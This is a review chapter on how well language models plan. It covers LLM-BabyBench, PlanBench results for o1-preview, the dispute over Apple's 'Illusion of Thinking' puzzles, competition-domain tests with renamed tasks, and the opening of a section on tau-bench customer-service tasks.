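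The benchmark includes 16 of BabyAI's 19 levels. The other three can generate unsolvable tasks, such as opening a green door when the only green key is locked behind it. Malek and colleagues adapted BabyAI's expert program to use the full map. The adapted program, OmniBot, solves every task in the benchmark, usually by the shortest route or one close to it.

In the following example, the agent is at (1,1) facing east, a box is at (2,1) and a ball is at (3,3). The first coordinate counts columns from the left, and the second counts rows from the top, so moving south increases the second coordinate.

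```
        x=1       x=2     x=3
y=1     agent →   box     .
y=2     .         .       .
y=3     .         .       ball
```

The agent must end up next to the ball. One possible plan goes south and then east, while another goes east first, as if the box weren't there. The table traces both plans.

| Step | South first | Agent afterwards | East first | Agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | (1,1), facing south | forward | (1,1), facing east (box in the way) |
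| 2 | forward | (1,2), facing south | forward | (1,1), facing east (box in the way) |
| 3 | forward | (1,3), facing south | right | (1,1), facing south |
| 4 | left | (1,3), facing east | forward | (1,2), facing south |
| 5 | forward | (2,3), facing east | | |

The first plan ends beside the ball. The second ends at (1,2) because the box blocks its path. Without the box, it would also have ended beside the ball, at (3,2). A Blocksworld validator would have rejected the second plan at its first step, but in BabyAI a blocked move has no effect and the episode continues.

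The benchmark's three tasks ask different things about such a map.

In **Predict**, the model is given the map and a sequence of actions and must work out the agent's final position and direction. For the second plan, the right answer is (1,2), facing south. A model that did not account for the box would answer (3,2), facing south. The main measure is the share of exactly correct answers. A second measure is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and true positions, which is the difference in columns plus the difference in rows. For the wrong answer above, it is 2.

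**Plan** gives the model the map and a target and asks for the actions. A plan succeeds if it brings the agent to the target when the simulator runs it. For successful plans, Malek and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score:

efficiency = number of actions in OmniBot's plan ÷ number of actions in the model's plan

The five-action plan above is the shortest possible. An agent could go through the middle of the room instead (right, forward, left, forward, forward, right), which takes six actions and would score 5/6, or 0.83, for efficiency. For failed plans, the benchmark records how far from the ball the agent finished. Success alone can overstate how well a model plans. Qwen2.5-72B once produced a meaningless sequence of 4,092 actions that happened to reach the ball partway through, and it counted as a success with an efficiency close to zero.

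In **Decompose**, the model is given a mission and must list the subgoals needed to complete it. There are five kinds of subgoal: go next to a particular square, open, close, pick up and drop. OmniBot carries out the list and can add subgoals when an obstacle blocks it. It isn't given the mission, so it can't supply a goal that the model left out.

Suppose the mission is to go to a blue key behind a closed blue door. A model might write only "go next to the blue key". OmniBot sets off, meets the door, adds the subgoal of opening it and reaches the key. A complete list would have told it to go to the door, open it and then go to the key. Three measures distinguish these answers:

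- The **comprehension rate** is the share of missions that succeed when OmniBot may add as many subgoals as it needs. Both lists would count.
- The **precision rate** is the share that succeed when OmniBot may add none. Only the complete list would count.
- The **assistance curve integral** (ACI) measures how much of OmniBot's work the model's list saves. M is the number of subgoals that OmniBot uses when it solves the mission by itself, including those it adds on the way, and N is the number it has to add to the model's list. If the mission succeeds, ACI = (M − N) ÷ M, with a minimum of 0. If the mission fails, ACI is 0.

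In the example, OmniBot would use two subgoals on its own (go to the key and open the door), so M is 2. The short list leaves OmniBot one subgoal to add and scores 0.5, while the complete list scores 1. The name comes from a graph of success against the number of subgoals OmniBot may add. Dividing the area under that graph by M gives the same score.

### Models predict better than they plan

In 2026, Malek and colleagues rewrote the paper under the title *Can Language Models Plan in Worlds They Can Simulate?*, with results for seven models. They used 20 random layouts for each level and three attempts at each task. The table shows the average single-attempt success rate as a percentage. The last column shows the plan length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, which they call its planning horizon.

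| Model | Predict, all | Predict, 26 or more actions | Plan, all | Plan, 21–30 actions | Plan, 31 or more actions | Planning horizon (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98.0 | 93 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 36.4 | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1 | 77 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 22.2 | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 74 | 70.9 | 45.4 | 13.1 | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 47 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 | about 9 |
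| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 18 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | under 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 | 14 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | under 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | under 7 |

On the largest grids (32 by 32 squares), Kimi-K2.5 solved 61.7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.8%. Stronger models have come out since.

All seven models still did better on Predict than on Plan. In PlanBench's 2023 tests, GPT-4 had been about equally bad at both. Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models cannot reliably plan in worlds they can simulate, and that their failures are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the rules.

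That conclusion is plausible, but the Predict scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The south-first plan in the example above never touches the box, so a model can work out where it ends by updating two coordinates and a direction, without using the map. Only a sequence that runs into something, such as the east-first plan, tests whether the model takes account of obstacles. Malek and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the stronger models also do well on levels with nine rooms and doors, where the layout matters more. Predict and Plan also use different levels, since Predict uses the 16 BabyAI levels and Plan uses purpose-built single rooms with up to 180 obstacles.

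We should also expect some gap between prediction and planning in any planner with limited time, because finding a plan can mean considering many routes, while predicting a plan's result means following only one. How the models searched is more informative than the gap itself.

### Searching for an L-shaped route

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their work, so Malek and colleagues could follow it. The models calculated the distance to the ball and proposed an L-shaped route. They then checked the list of objects for anything on that route. If something was in the way, they moved the route over by a row or column and checked again. They used the first route that seemed clear.

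In the three-by-three example, a model using this method would first propose going east and then south, find the box at (2,1), and switch to going south and then east. The method works well when some simple route is clear, but otherwise the models have no good way to continue. In one failed response, Claude Opus 4.6 tried rows 14, 13 and 15 in turn, went back to row 14, tried to step around the first obstacle, met another, and settled on a route it had not finished checking. It kept no record of the routes it had ruled out. On the largest grids, its failed responses mentioned blocked squares more than three times as often as its successful ones.

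The scores fit this description. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of tasks where the shortest route was at most three actions longer than it would have been in an empty room, but only 5% where it was at least 17 actions longer. Successful plans were close to the shortest possible length on every grid size. An agent that searched more broadly and ran out of time would be more likely to find some roundabout routes.

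Malek and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the length of the required plan. Within the 16-by-16 grids, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97% of the third of tasks with the shortest solutions and 38% of the third with the longest, so grid size is not the only cause. But tasks with longer solutions also tend to need larger detours, and the benchmark has not separated the two effects. Crowding also affects success. With 120 objects in the room, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.3% of tasks on a 24-by-24 grid and 80.0% on a 32-by-32 grid, where the objects were further apart.

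The results also depend on how long a model is allowed to reason. Malek and colleagues left each model's reasoning setting at its default and describe the scores as measuring planning in a single pass. But by default, Kimi-K2.5 reasoned for four to six minutes, and it had twice the output limit of the others on Plan. Its lead on long plans may come partly from this extra time. However, 28 of its 240 attempts on the largest grids returned no answer and counted as failures. About 70% of the rest succeeded.

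Kimi-K2.5 also failed more often through inconsistency than inability. With three attempts at each Plan task, it solved 95.0% at least once, compared with 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. A planning horizon of about 30 actions is therefore not a fixed limit on the plans it can find. If Kimi-K2.5 could test its plans in the simulator and keep one that worked, it would solve nearly every task within three attempts.

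### Subgoals that leave out the doors

On Decompose, the models usually understood the mission but left out steps needed to complete it. Their comprehension rates ranged from 76% to 89%, and their precision rates from 36% to 72%. The gap between the two rates was wider for longer missions. The table shows two models' rates in per cent, by the number of subgoals that OmniBot needed.

| Subgoals needed | Missions | Kimi-K2.5, comprehension | Kimi-K2.5, precision | GPT-5.4, comprehension | GPT-5.4, precision |
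|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 131 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.1 |
| 3–4 | 109 | 75.5 | 70.9 | 74.6 | 41.6 |
| 5–6 | 30 | 88.9 | 58.9 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| 7–9 | 31 | 74.2 | 36.6 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| 10 or more | 19 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 56.1 | 0.0 |

All seven models had a precision rate of zero on the longest missions. In one of these missions, GPT-5.4 had to open a red door, go to a blue door and pick up a green key. Its list included a subgoal for opening the red door but none for the three other doors the agent had to open on the way. OmniBot needed 20 subgoals to solve this mission by itself and had to add 11 to GPT-5.4's list, so the list's ACI was (20 − 11) ÷ 20, or 0.45. Li and colleagues found the same fault in household plans, where models left out opening a container because the instruction didn't mention it.

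The zero is partly a result of how OmniBot works. Whenever a mission involves picking something up, OmniBot later puts the object down so that it doesn't interfere with another instruction. A model has no reason to include this step unless the mission calls for it, but the precision rate requires it. ACI is fairer because a missing step lowers the score by only a fraction. ACI also fell on missions needing ten or more subgoals, to 0.38 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.21 for GPT-5.4. The models' drafts therefore saved OmniBot the least work on these long missions, where they would have been most useful.

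Four of the seven models also had low comprehension rates, between 3% and 7%, on missions to put one object next to another. These low rates barely show in an average over all missions.

### How the prompt describes the world

A model that receives the whole map as text still has to find the relevant information in it. In an earlier round of tests with different models, Malek and colleagues wrote the same maps in three formats and compared scores on Predict. The models answered correctly 56.8% of the time with ordinary prose, 59.3% with JSON, and 61.1% with a short introduction followed by a bulleted list. Although more predictions were correct with JSON than with prose, they were further from the true position on average (2.65 squares compared with 2.34). Malek and colleagues used the bulleted list for all their main results.

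The four-point difference is small compared with the gaps between models, but the comparison covered only Predict, where many answers don't depend on the objects. The format could matter more for Plan, where the model has to check each square of a route against a list of up to 180 objects in no useful order. None of the three formats draws the map as a grid, which would put neighbouring squares close together in the text.

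Plancraft shows a larger effect when the state comes from a screenshot, with the crafting problems kept the same. Llama 3.3 70B solved 16% of tasks when it had an exact text description of the inventory, and 6% when an image-recognition program produced the description from a screenshot. GPT-4o mini fell from 11% to 3% under the same change, and to 1% when it received the screenshots directly.

Ambiguous wording in the prompt also lowered one model's rank in LLM-BabyBench. The prompt describes a subgoal for going next to the square (x, y), by which Malek and colleagues meant the square that contains the object. Claude Opus 4.6 often gave the square beside the object instead, so OmniBot stopped one square too far away, and the next command, such as opening a door, had nothing to act on. In missions to open a door, Claude Opus 4.6 read the command this way 55% of the time and succeeded in 6%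 of those attempts, compared with 93% when it used the intended reading. Its overall comprehension rate of 78.9% was the second lowest of the seven models, but it had the highest rate on answers that followed the intended reading. The overall rate therefore includes failures that came from misreading the command rather than the mission.

### An interactive world with little interaction

BabyAI is an interactive world, but LLM-BabyBench's tests are open-loop, meaning that the model answers without feedback from the world. PlanBench's tests are also open-loop, but they use blocks instead of a map. In LLM-BabyBench, only OmniBot responds to obstacles, and only in the Decompose task. The BabyAI tasks in the game collection BALROG show the model a partial view and ask for one action at a time.

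The open-loop design makes failures easier to interpret. If a model is given the position of every object and all the rules, a bad plan cannot be due to poor vision, missing vocabulary or failed exploration. Malek and colleagues therefore argue that the scores are an upper bound on what the same models, queried in the same way, could achieve in practical applications, where an agent also needs vision, memory and the ability to interpret unclear instructions.

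That bound does not apply to agents that receive feedback. In the three-by-three example, an open-loop plan that overlooks the box fails. A closed-loop agent with the same plan would find after its first step that it had not moved. It could then turn south and still reach the ball, wasting only one action. On the larger grids, many of the failed plans may overlook only one or two objects, and an agent that saw the result of each move could correct such mistakes. A model's score on Plan could therefore be well below its success rate as an agent in the same room.

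## Reasoning models on classical planning problems (2024 to 2026)

GPT-4's failures on renamed Blocksworld no longer looked like a general limit of language models once developers began training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, which write out their working at length before they answer.

### o1-preview on PlanBench

Kambhampati's group, which had argued that language models retrieve familiar plans instead of reasoning, first tested o1-preview within a week of its release in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) extended those tests in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. They tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld tasks in all three wordings, and o1-preview on 200 Logistics tasks as well. The prompts for these results contained no worked example.

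| Tasks | o1-preview (%) | o1-preview, average time (seconds) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary words | 97.8 | 40 | 56.6 |
| Blocksworld, deceptive words | 52.8 | 83 | 19.1 |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 37.3 | 111 | 3.5 |
| Logistics, ordinary words | 94 | 84 | – |
| Logistics, random strings | 52 | 167 | – |

o1-preview solved 52.8% of the deceptive tasks, on which no earlier model had passed 5%. Adding a worked example lowered its score to 41.6%. It also solved 224 of the 600 tasks (37.3%) in the random version, which it could not have seen in training because the random strings were new. The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is harder to interpret, because the group also switched from English to PDDL for the random version.

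The classical planner Fast Downward again solved every task, in 0.12 or 0.13 seconds on average. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview took more than 300 times as long and still got 2% of the tasks wrong. In their first report, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that 100 tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o, while running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost almost nothing.

The group also generated 110 larger Blocksworld tasks in ordinary words, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. The group used an early version that seemed to have a limit on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered this score.

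Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether o1-preview could recognise an impossible task by adding one condition to the goals of 100 small tasks so that no plan could satisfy them. In the three-block example, requiring C on A as well as A on B and B on C would make the goal impossible, because the tower would have to form a circle. o1-preview correctly called 27% of the tasks unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19%, and gave a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for the other 54%. With random strings and a worked example, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable tasks and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

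Older models rarely declared any task unsolvable, so they almost never did so wrongly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable in one of 1,440. The tasks differ, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for o1-preview, but o1-preview seems to have been more likely to declare a task unsolvable, without reliably distinguishing unsolvable tasks from solvable ones.

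Some of o1-preview's advantage may have come from checking its own drafts. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning, but researchers at Google DeepMind produced a similar gain in an ordinary model by adding explicit checks. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan and then go through it one action at a time, checking the preconditions and working out the next state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt. This raised its score on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld tasks from 49.8% to 89.3%, with a validator used only for the final scoring.

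In earlier experiments, models judged their own plans poorly. Bohnet and colleagues attribute much of their success to a prompt that restates every action's preconditions and explains how to derive each new state. Their result suggests that 2024 models could apply the rules of Blocksworld better than their first answers showed.

### Apple's puzzles and the impossible river crossings

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

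- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.
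- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks, much as in Blocksworld.

"The Illusion of Thinking" ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy fell to about zero, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left.

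Two further results suggested that the models' failures were not simply due to too little search. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

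The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. One of its two main objections was that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. All the larger puzzles used a boat for three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across.

The other objection was that a long answer may not fit within the model's output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the solution to a puzzle with 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. This shows that they had learned the algorithm, but programs for Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model could easily reproduce one from its training text.

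The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it was full of errors, but its objection about river crossings is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a re-run of two of the puzzles, states that a crossing with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. At most five pairs can therefore cross with a boat for three. Three pairs can cross with a boat for two, so the 11-move puzzle that Claude failed was solvable.

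In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped river crossings with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result remains, because the models' accuracy on Hanoi begins to collapse at seven or eight disks. Lawsen acknowledged that solutions of this length need far fewer tokens than the limit allows, but suggested that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. However, an answer that merely stopped early would contain only legal moves, and the simulator usually found an illegal move long before the end of the solution, for example within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks.

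The finding that survives is narrower than the paper's title. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out hundreds of exact moves, even when they had the algorithm. This need not mean that their reasoning broke down at a certain size, since a small, steady error rate would produce much the same curve. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, or 255 moves. If every move has the same chance of being right, that chance is about 99.3%:

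0.9933²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.18

Nine disks take 511 moves, so the same 99.3% accuracy per move gives a success rate of about 3% for the whole puzzle. That is less than one expected success in 25 attempts, so the observed score of zero is unsurprising.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The prompt gave the language model a rule for choosing which disk to move at each step and asked for only the first part of the solution to a ten-disk puzzle. It also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

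Shojaee and colleagues object that the collapse remains when they set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which removes chance from the choice of each token. That rules out unlucky sampling but not other small errors, such as misreading which disk is on top. The collapse point also depends heavily on the temperature setting. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at four blocks with the temperature at zero, but not until 30 blocks with normal sampling.

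A constant error rate doesn't explain all the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, although a constant rate would put it at about the same move in both. Accumulated slips also can't explain a river crossing that goes wrong at the fourth or fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings in training because these are rare on the web.

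### Does a longer plan mean a harder task?

The dispute was partly about what makes one planning task harder than another. Researchers often measure difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, because a search program can calculate it exactly and it does not depend on the model being tested.

Debnath and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, and show that a program can estimate this length without solving the task. They use h_add, a standard heuristic from planning research, which assumes that actions never undo anything and adds up how many rounds of actions each unmet goal would need. Across three sets of tasks, including Blocksworld and its renamed version, the heuristic's ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.931 with the ranking by shortest plan. All of these tasks had shortest plans of at most 12 steps, because the search used to find those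 plans stopped at that length.

Plan length can be a poor guide to difficulty when the tasks come from different puzzles. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues illustrate this with Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls. A 29-step Gripper plan mostly repeats one simple pattern, whereas a much shorter Blocksworld plan may require the solver to see that achieving one goal too early blocks another. Lawsen makes the same point about Tower of Hanoi. A simple rule determines every move, so a solver that knows the rule never has to compare alternatives.

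The difficulty of a planning problem also depends on whether any valid plan counts or only the shortest. In Blocks World, a solver can always take every stack apart and build the goal from the table up. This works for any number of blocks and needs almost no search, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large task. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the shortest solution but accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instruction would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was scored on.

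Plan length therefore works best as a measure of how many chances a model has to make a mistake. It can show how well a model sustains its performance within one puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues say they use it for this purpose, not to compare puzzles. LLM-BabyBench showed that plan length can mislead even within one puzzle, because tasks with long routes also tended to need larger detours. The decline of o1-preview on larger Blocksworld tasks is similarly ambiguous, since those tasks had more blocks as well as longer plans.

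### Eight competition domains and 360 new tasks

PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. In a study first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on tasks as large as those planning researchers use for their own programs. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and a classical planner produced plans of more than 1,000 steps for some tasks.

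Each model received the task in PDDL, with example plans from two other domains and a short list of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. Any plan that VAL accepted counted as a solution.

The classical planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The researchers also ran the models with every name replaced by a random string, a change that does not affect the planners. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

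| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
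| Rovers | Coordinate rovers that collect samples and images | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 tasks | | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Performance improved quickly across earlier models. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none after renaming. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 157 with ordinary names and 93 after renaming.

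Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner, but that lead depends on the mix of domains. Gemini was ahead by 21 tasks in Childsnack and 15 in Spanner. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu led by 181 to 156. The planners also have different strengths. DecStar solved 38 Spanner tasks, and LAMA solved 34 Rovers tasks. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, eight more than Gemini.

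Each model attempted each task only once, so the scores are somewhat uncertain. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random names are unlikely to help, so differences of a few tasks in one domain are probably due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the best model had matched individual competition winners than that it had overtaken them.

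Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. A model that finds the pattern can write it out for hundreds of objects without considering alternatives. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which gives a valid plan but often not the shortest one. Gemini did much worse than the planners in Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles, and in Sokoban, where the agent can push boxes but not pull them.

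The models also wrote very long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 in Miconic had 1,729. The failures that Apple's researchers observed after a few dozen or a hundred moves therefore did not mark a fixed limit for language models. However, Apple tested older models, and Miconic tasks, which involve moving lift passengers, can be easy even when the plans are long. All three planners solved every Miconic task. Later models still have trouble with Hanoi. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the Apple approach to nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro, attributes the sharp collapse on Hanoi to small errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

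Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds for the tasks they solved, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. The planners also had fixed limits on memory and time, while the models could use whatever their providers allowed.

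In an invited talk listed by ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Jendrik Seipp, one of the study's three authors, says that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, although the best models now beat the strongest planners in several domains. He would rather have the model build a planner. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift toward this approach, since a planner that a model has written once can run many times without calling the model again.

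### Did the models recognise the renamed domains?

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after renaming, or 5.7% of its total. One possible reason is that it recognized the puzzles despite the new names. A model that recognizes a renamed puzzle as Sokoban can use what it has learned about Sokoban.

Corrêa and colleagues checked for this by reading Gemini's reasoning, which Google makes available. Gemini consistently identified the Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport domains from their structure alone, but never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

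Gemini lost seven tasks in the four domains that it did not identify, going from 141 to 134, and seven in the four that it did, going from 104 to 97. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more in the domains it did not identify. This is good evidence that Gemini did not need to name a domain to plan in it. Training may still have helped, since all eight domains were public. A model could have learned how to handle puzzles with Spanner's structure and applied that knowledge without mentioning Spanner.

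Gemini produced much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026), which combines a language model with a validator, found the same effect with Qwen3-32B. The deceptive words lengthened the model's reasoning so much that the system needed a larger token allowance to do well. Both results fit the idea that unfamiliar names make a task harder to read and keep track of, even for a model that can solve it.

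GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 depended far more on ordinary names. After renaming, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer. The effect of renaming now varies so much between models that one model's result is little help in predicting another's.

In an experiment published in October 2026, Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless labels, in stages.

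| Names replaced | Tasks solved (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 52–80 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 47–76 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 33–63 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 24–53 |
| All | 40.0 | 26–55 |

This experiment does not show whether Gemini or GPT-5 can handle renamed tasks, although its result resembles the earlier findings and the paper is newer than Corrêa and colleagues' study. It tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model that is not a reasoning model, and limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. The tasks were also tiny by comparison, drawn from a pool in which the typical shortest plan had four steps and the longest had ten.

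Its design is still useful because using the same tasks at every stage keeps their structure constant. The model solved 27 tasks with ordinary names and 16 with all names replaced, and this difference is probably real. The intervals are too wide to tell whether success falls steadily or drops at some point in between.

In a second test in the same paper, on separate sets of 40 tasks, the same model solved 30% in ordinary wording and 35% in renamed wording, so the effect disappeared. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B fell from 40% to 0% on those sets. Debnath and colleagues leave the larger model's odd pattern as an open question. Differences between the task sets may explain some of it, and 40 tasks are too few to be sure.

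### What remains of the retrieval argument

The main evidence that language models plan by retrieval was that their scores fell sharply when the names in a task were replaced with meaningless ones. This evidence still applies to GPT-4 and the other models of that period, but it no longer supports the claim about language models in general, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 231 large tasks with such names, almost as many as a competition-winning planner.

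Kambhampati's group had already changed its position in response to o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe ordinary language models as "approximate retrievers", but they call o1 an "approximate reasoner" and treat it as a new kind of system. They guess that OpenAI trained it to choose useful reasoning steps by rewarding good results, much as earlier programs learned to choose moves in board games. They still object that such models are expensive, do not guarantee correct plans, and become less reliable as tasks grow.

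The group had said in advance what kind of result would count against retrieval, and it accepted that result when it came. This makes its reply look less like a way of protecting the theory, even though any model that passes the test can be moved into the other category. The division between two kinds of model is harder to defend, because Bohnet and colleagues raised an ordinary model's score by 40 points just by having it check its work. Their result suggests that the two kinds differ only in degree, at least on Blocksworld in its ordinary wording.

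The objections about cost and guarantees still hold, and Corrêa and colleagues agree with both. The third objection has weakened. In 2024, o1-preview failed most Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer the newest models, so their scores may understate what current models can do.

Reasoning models may still be retrieving something more abstract than a sequence of moves, such as a general method for a familiar type of puzzle. Gemini's table-first method in Blocksworld fits that description. But choosing a suitable method and applying it correctly to hundreds of new objects is a large part of what people usually mean by planning, and it's very different from what GPT-4 did when it copied the order of actions in a worked example.

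New domains would test this possibility better than new names, because a renamed domain keeps a structure that a model may have learned in training. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two new domains, one about assigning traffic to servers and one about placing hospital patients. The models they tested did not do systematically worse on these than on Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, which is evidence against a strong reliance on familiar structures. However, they deliberately excluded reasoning models, so the result does not show how Gemini or GPT-5 would do on a previously unpublished domain.

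## Scores that agents can earn without planning (2024 to 2026)

Unlike formal puzzles such as Blocksworld, tests that imitate everyday work rarely have a complete formal model for a validator to use. Most compare the final state with an expected one, and an agent can sometimes reach that state without the ability the task was meant to test.

### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, and 50 airline tasks, such as bookings and refunds.

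In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer will choose whichever option saves more money but wants to hear both amounts, which are $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange. The agent passes if its messages contain both figures and the return is the only change to the database.

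The company, rather than the customer, sets the policy that constrains the agent. The tools enforce some of its rules, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not on file. The agent must apply other rules without help from the tools, such as how many bags a passenger can check for free. If the agent gets the number wrong, the booking still goes through, and the mistake appears only when the checker compares databases.

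Some of the rules require planning. An agent can use the exchange tool only once per order, so it must first find out everything the customer wants to exchange. In one failed run, GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the second. This resembles putting A on B too early in the three-block puzzle, except that the agent can't undo the exchange.

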